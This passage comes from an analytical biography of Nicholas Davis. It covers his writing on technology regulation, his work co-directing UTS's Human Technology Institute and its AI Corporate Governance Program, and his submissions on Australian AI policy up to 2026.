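Their estimate that replacing 5% of the world's connected devices would take 71 million new ones is probably also too low. It implies a total of 1.4 billion devices, which is fewer than the number of people using the app in their own example. Recovery would be even harder with a realistic number of devices to replace, especially since China made 90% of the world's mobile phones and computers in 2018.

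Davis and Pipikaite's advice is sounder than their arithmetic. They wanted governments and companies to rehearse such an attack in scenario exercises, so they could react faster, and to plan for working without digital tools. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk lost 49,000 laptops and the contacts on its staff's phones. Keeping essential information on paper is a cheap precaution, even if the global attack never happens.

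### Rules for technology companies

In July 2021 Davis and Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia discussed AI in the courts and policing on the Carnegie Council podcast *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, & the Rule of Law*. He published his main writing on regulation with his Thunderbird colleagues in 2022.

*Rethinking technology policy and governance for the 21st Century* (Davis, Signé and Esposito, 2022), a January commentary for the Brookings Institution, begins with how slowly governments respond to new technology. Cars had existed for almost a century and were killing over 50,000 Americans a year before the federal government took road safety seriously in 1970. Digital products spread much faster, and three obstacles make them harder to regulate. Rules differ between cities, countries and regions, which weakens them and burdens smaller firms that might compete with the big platforms.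 The companies suspected of causing harm hold the data needed to measure it. Governments and citizens also depend on these companies' services, which limits how far governments can act against them.

The commentary proposes three remedies. First, policymakers should state their goals and admit the trade-offs, including conflicts between their own laws. For example, European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but the draft Digital Services Act would have pushed platforms to monitor posts constantly, which could threaten free speech. Second, countries should share evidence on which rules work, develop open technical standards together and perhaps arrange access to the algorithms and data of the most important firms. The working paper behind the commentary, *Interoperable, agile, and balanced*, adds that countries should collect evidence of critical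 incidents. The third remedy is agile governance, which Davis had already promoted at the Forum.

Cooperation between countries would help with fragmented rules, and shared access would help with missing data. None of the remedies does much about dependence, because a government that runs its services on a company's systems still has to be careful with that company, however transparent or agile its rules are. A firm also has no clear reason to open its algorithms to inspection unless a law forces it to.

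In May, Davis, Esposito and Signé (2022) applied the argument to privacy in *'Agile governance' could redesign policy on data protection. Here's why that matters*. Between 2010 and 2020, 20 jurisdictions in Asia passed new data privacy laws, all different in important ways. A company that meets Europe's strict standard must still check its systems against each of them. The complexity also hurts consumers, because it leaves them less well protected and makes it harder for agencies to work together on enforcement. The article called China's Personal Information Protection Law "upcoming", although the law had taken effect the previous November.

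Agile governance is an odd solution to fragmentation, because countries' rules could easily drift further apart if each country experiments and revises them more often. The article's better answer is agreement between governments, such as the "Agile Nations" pact that Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom had signed.

Davis and his co-authors were more candid about the method's limits than the Forum had been in 2018. They acknowledged that globalisation leaves states with fewer options, that trade-offs are hard to measure even afterwards, and that consulting outsiders is burdensome because they disagree and put their own interests first. The last point comes close to the objection that companies gain too much influence over their own rules. The article calls for overcoming these constraints but does not explain how.

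Later that month, Davis went further on who should have power in *Digital Platforms & Democracy* (2022), an essay for the Carnegie Council. He argued that social media lets people participate without giving them control. Shareholders own the platforms, and employees write the code that governs them, which users never approve. He suggested recommending more varied content, using people's data to serve them instead of to earn revenue, and perhaps moving to decentralised applications that users own. The essay does not explain how user ownership would work or why current shareholders would give up theirs.

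## Industry professor and co-director at UTS Sydney

UTS began the AI work that became Davis's main job while he was still writing with his Thunderbird colleagues. UTS (2021) announced in July that Edward Santow, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, would join on 1 September as an industry professor, the title UTS gives to people it recruits from outside academia to work with business and government. Santow was to lead an initiative to build Australia's "strategic capability" in AI. It would teach senior leaders to set AI strategy, offer targeted courses to key staff in sectors that invest heavily in AI, such as finance, and teach workers everywhere how AI affects their jobs.

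UTS does not appear to have published a start date for Davis. On 24 August 2021, UTS (2021) welcomed two new industry professors, Santow and the education specialist Leslie Loble, without mentioning him. By October 2022 he was speaking publicly as co-director of the Human Technology Institute (HTI) and Industry Professor of Emerging Technology, so he most likely joined between those dates. An undated biography from HCSS describes HTI as a new initiative to build Australia's capability in responsible AI. UTS had described Santow's project in much the same way, so the institute seems to have grown out of it.

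### The launch and the three labs

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched HTI on 18 October 2022 in front of 180 guests. In a speech at the launch, Santow (2022) called Davis "my co-founder" and argued for the institute on human rights grounds. He described children, some as young as 12, whom police in New South Wales repeatedly visited at home and at school because an algorithm had marked them as likely offenders. More than half the children on the list were Aboriginal, though Aboriginal people make up less than 3% of the state's population.

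In his own speech, Davis described the unfairness he had seen in his work for Gavi. His remedy was "partnership-driven action", which HTI would organise through three labs.

- **The Skills Lab** gives people the "minimum viable understanding" they need for good strategic decisions. At the Forum this had been a principle in a book, and HTI now had to teach it.
- **The Tools Lab** develops ways to find bias in AI systems, build data ethics into them and assess how well an organisation governs its technology.
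- **The Policy Lab** designs and promotes new rules. Davis gave the example of a model law on facial recognition, which HTI had just published.

HTI's first three advisory partners were the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG Australia, and the software company Atlassian. Davis also thanked four project partners: LexisNexis, Transport for NSW, Microsoft, and the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation.

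These are odd allies for an institute that wants to correct an unfair distribution of power, since most are large organisations that sell or use the technology. Davis presumably reasoned that they make the decisions, so they are the ones who need to understand them. But a director who understands AI better will not necessarily share its benefits more widely, and the speech did not explain how better understanding would lead to wider sharing.

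In late 2022 UTS appointed a third director, Sally Cripps, a statistician from the national science agency, CSIRO. Cripps took charge of the technical work. The Human Technology Institute now lists Cripps as Director, Technology, Santow as Director, Policy and Governance, and Davis as Director, Strategy and Operations. Biographies usually call Davis co-director, apparently a simpler name for the same job. The institute's website still gave both titles for Davis at the start of December 2026, and there is no sign that he has changed posts.

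### Teaching company boards about AI

Davis is most closely associated with HTI's AI Corporate Governance Program, which began in September 2022 with funding from Minderoo and help from the three advisory partners. AI corporate governance means the roles, rules and checks by which a company directs and oversees its use of AI. The program aimed to find out how Australian companies were doing this, identify good practice, and persuade boards to adopt it.

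Its first big report, *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, appeared in May 2023. UTS (2023) named Davis and Lauren Solomon, who then ran the programme, as the report's leaders. They drew on surveys, interviews and workshops with more than 300 directors and executives, although a later HTI timeline gives 400 for this stage of the research. About two-thirds of Australian organisations were using AI or actively planning to.

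In a survey of 268 corporate leaders in late 2022 and early 2023, most said they did not know where and how their own organisations were using AI, and that they lacked the skills and frameworks to guide it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the survey took place just before staff began using such tools at work on their own initiative. HTI later found that staff were doing this without their managers' knowledge, and that suppliers were adding AI to software that companies already had.

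HTI sorts the possible harms of AI by their source. An AI system can fail, for example by giving women worse credit scores. Someone can use it to mislead or attack people, as with deepfakes and personalised phishing emails. Or an organisation can use it too much or in the wrong place, as when facial recognition erodes everyone's privacy. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Testing may catch a biased credit score, but a facial recognition system can pass every accuracy test and still be a bad idea. Davis had made much the same point about vaccine technology.

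The researchers then identified eight elements of good governance:

1. accountability, roles and responsibilities
2. governance structures
3. people, skills and culture
4. strategy, principles and policies
5. practices, processes and controls
6. supporting infrastructure
7. stakeholder engagement and impact assessment
8. monitoring, reporting and evaluation

Under this framework, a bank buying a credit-scoring system would make an executive accountable for it, decide which committee approves it, and train the staff who will use it. The bank would also test the scores for bias, ask customers and employees how the system might affect them, and keep checking the results after launch. A careful bank would do much of this for any important system, and HTI found that directors particularly wanted to know what else AI requires.

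In January 2024 HTI asked about 90 people at a symposium on AI governance which elements of it got the most attention and which were hardest. The participants came from business, government, universities and civil society. They said companies were writing principles and setting up committees, but fewer had working controls or kept checking their systems afterwards. They found it hardest to engage the people affected, build the right skills and culture, and monitor results. The average company was probably further behind, since these participants were interested enough in AI governance to attend a symposium on it.

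*Invisible Bystanders*, research done with the polling firm Essential Media and published in May 2024, supported the point about engagement. Most of the workers in the study felt that employers were imposing AI on them without meaningful consultation. They began with little knowledge of the technology and little trust in how companies would use it, but after discussing it in depth they raised detailed ethical, legal and practical problems that a manager would want to know about. The research was qualitative, so it cannot show how common each view is, but it weakens the argument that staff wouldn't understand AI well enough to be consulted.

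### Three years of results

HTI's most widely distributed work is a set of materials for directors, published with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) in June 2024. The main document is AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*. It comes with an introduction to AI, a summary of the eight elements and a checklist for small businesses and non-profits.

The AICD sent the materials to its 52,000 members, who downloaded them more than 8,000 times in the first week, according to the Human Technology Institute's *Awareness to Action*, a review of the programme's first three years. That is a good response to a governance document, but one director could have downloaded all four items, and the count doesn't show how many people read them.

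UTS (2025) released the review on 19 August 2025. By HTI's count, the programme had directly engaged more than 1,000 directors, executives and other professionals. It had run over 15 workshops, given more than 20 webinars, presentations and briefings, and published case studies of UTS, KPMG and the telecoms company Telstra.

The programme's last and most ambitious aim was to significantly increase directors' commitment to concrete action, but the evidence that it did so is weak. HTI points to active engagement, practical advice and an informal network in which people share what they have learned, but these could all exist without any company changing what it does. The review reports no repeat of the survey of 268 leaders, the obvious way to measure progress. It cites the Australian Responsible AI Index for 2024, in which 78% of organisations said their use of AI was in line with responsible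 practices but only 29% said they had put such practices in place. HTI concluded that governance was improving but had not reached a turning point. Davis also said that many organisations were "still at the start of their journey".

Minderoo has extended its funding to 2027, with more focus on financial services and non-profits. It is also paying for separate work on what laws are needed against harmful uses of AI and how regulators can enforce them.

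Davis's share of this work is smaller than a list of HTI publications suggests. The table shows whom HTI and UTS credit for the programme's main works.

| Publication | Date | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| *The State of AI Governance in Australia* | May 2023 | Led by Solomon and Davis |
| *Invisible Bystanders* | May 2024 | Llewellyn Spink led the work, with Essential Media |
| *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* | June 2024 | Spink led the work, with the AICD |
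| Briefings on global regulation and on people, skills and culture | July and December 2024 | Gaby Carney, lead author |
| *A Guide to Worker Engagement on AI* | June 2025 | Spink led the work |
| *Awareness to Action* | August 2025 | HTI, with no named author |

Solomon ran the programme until April 2024 and later became a special adviser at the National AI Centre, a government body. Spink, a former lawyer at the Australian Human Rights Commission, now runs the programme. As co-director, Davis may well have shaped publications that others led, but only the first report in the table lists him as a leader.

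In June 2026 the programme published a second version of the directors' guide, and in September it published guidance on AI risk in financial services with the Actuaries Institute. The Human Technology Institute's current *AI Corporate Governance Program* page lists Minderoo, Gilbert + Tobin and Atlassian as supporters. KPMG is no longer listed, and HTI does not explain why there.

### Corporate partners and independence

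HTI says it provides independent expert advice. It also depends on companies with a commercial interest in AI. KPMG and Gilbert + Tobin can sell advice to businesses that worry about AI, and Atlassian makes software that any new rules would affect. These partners supplied expertise and legal advice, and put HTI in touch with company directors. In November 2023 UTS reported that HTI had also advised Atlassian on a tool for reviewing Atlassian's own technology.

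The case studies are the weakest point. HTI presented Telstra, KPMG and UTS as leading organisations, but KPMG was an advisory partner and UTS is HTI's own university. HTI also acknowledged that it had to negotiate with the organisations it wanted to profile. The case studies can still be informative, but they are not independent assessments.

HTI names its funders and partners openly and describes its work as independent, but *Awareness to Action* does not explain how HTI handles conflicts of interest. There is no evidence that a partner changed a finding, and some of HTI's work is awkward for business, including its research on workers and its calls for binding law. The calls for binding law are more reassuring about Atlassian, which would have to comply, than about consultants and lawyers, who gain clients from new obligations.

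HTI's audience may also influence its advice in a subtler way. HTI learned that directors respond better when they hear about AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and it advises presenting governance as a source of value. This probably helps sell governance to directors, but it works less well when protecting people costs a company money and brings it nothing in return. Those cases require the law.

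### Advisory roles and honours

Davis also advises the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, as a member of its Consultative Panel, according to his ASPI biography. In May 2024, ASIC and HTI held a joint symposium on how regulators should deal with AI, with public panels and a roundtable of 40 specialists.

HCSS lists him as an expert for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. Its biography of him does not describe what he contributed, and nothing else in his published work at UTS deals mainly with military AI. He is also on the board of a European academy for innovation management and is a Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts in London.

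Davis became a fellow of the Royal Society of New South Wales on 17 September 2025, one of 13 new fellows (*Society welcomes new Members and Fellows*, 2025). In its list of fellows, the society calls him "a global leader in the governance and policy direction of artificial intelligence". Cripps had become a fellow two years earlier.

### The case for an AI law

HTI spent much of its early effort telling directors that their legal duties and other general laws already apply to AI, so it was not a "wild west". ASIC's chair, Joseph Longo, agreed at the January 2024 symposium, but he titled his speech *We're Not There Yet* and cautioned in the subtitle that current regulation might not be sufficient. Davis has taken much the same position, arguing that companies must obey existing law and that Parliament should improve it.

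Davis is named more often on his policy work than on the governance programme. In August 2023, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) sent the government a submission on safe and responsible AI that set out a regulatory strategy for Australia. A year later, the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and published a voluntary safety standard, also with ten guardrails, for any organisation using the technology. In *How Australia's new AI 'guardrails' can clean up the messy market*, Davis welcomed the two documents as setting clear expectations for everyone from developers to businesses that run a chatbot. He was commenting partly on his own institute's work, since HTI counts its contribution to the voluntary standard among the programme's achievements.

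Davis set out his views most fully in September 2025. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over ten years. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, objected that the commission had not put a comparable figure on AI's harms. They also expected a few large companies, many of them based overseas, to collect most of the gains unless the government intervened.

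They suggested making a rough estimate of the annual cost by multiplying three quantities: how widely organisations use AI for important decisions, how often those systems fail or do damage, and how much harm each failure causes. Nobody has good figures for the second quantity, and the submission asked the government to commission independent modelling of the harms.

Their own example was scams. Australians lost over $2 billion to scams in 2024, and a news report attributed a rise of more than 25% in early 2025 to AI, which suggested an extra cost of about $500 million a year. This estimate is shaky because it depends on AI having caused the whole increase and on a few months' trend continuing. Losses had also fallen in 2024 from $2.7 billion the year before, when criminals already had access to generative AI. Even if the figure is right, it comes to $5 billion over ten years, or about 4%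 of the projected gain. Scams are only one kind of harm, but the example supports the argument less than it seems to.

The better evidence concerns governments. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used a crude algorithm to demand repayments from welfare recipients, was supposed to save $1.7 billion but led to $2.4 billion in payouts. In the Netherlands, a system that relied on machine learning falsely accused 35,000 families of childcare fraud. Davis and his co-authors acknowledged that Robodebt was not AI, and their British and Canadian examples also involved failures of more ordinary software. These cases are a fair warning about what happens when officials trust an automated system, including AI, and nobody checks it, but they don't tell us how often AI will fail.

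The submission proposed a "third way" to regulate AI, between leaving it alone and writing a detailed law for it. The government would first quickly review the most serious risks and see where existing law falls short. It would fill most gaps with rules that apply to any technology, starting with privacy reforms it had already promised. It would also pass a framework law for high-risk AI, with standard definitions and a process for assessing risk. Other laws could depart from this framework where there was good reason. The government would also give regulators the staff and powers to enforce these rules.

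The framework law is the most contentious part. Davis and colleagues argued that amending laws one at a time would never produce consistent definitions across the economy. But the law could add another layer of rules for businesses, and every exception could make the framework less consistent. Its effects would depend heavily on how broadly Parliament defined "high-risk". The proposal is firmer than the agile governance Davis had promoted at the Forum. It still focuses rules on outcomes so that they last as technology changes, but it relies less on companies' good intentions and more on Parliament and regulators.

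In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government instead avoided the mandatory rules it had previously proposed, according to Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*. Labor also rejected a separate AI law, which had the support of Husic, the minister who had launched HTI. The plan relied on existing legislation and promised $29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute.

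Davis responded politely, saying in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) that the plan "uses all the right language" and rightly put workers and communities at its centre. He wanted the government to move quickly from commitments to action, above all on privacy. In a statement from UTS's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025), he said businesses would not invest in AI, or in governing it properly, until they understood and trusted the government's policy. He did not mention the framework law he had called for less than three months earlier in either set of quoted remarks. Sue Keay, director of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was blunter and said the plan lacked real investment and urgency.

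In the interview, Davis said that algorithms influence prices, loans and services without people knowing it. He compared the protections people need to the twentieth-century reforms that made companies liable for unsafe products. The comparison is imperfect, as his own remarks suggest, because a customer charged more by an algorithm may never find out, whereas someone hurt by a faulty toaster knows about it. Liability would help only if companies also had to disclose what their systems do, or if regulators could inspect them.

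In November 2026, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made more than 40 recommendations, and its report covers ideas from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.
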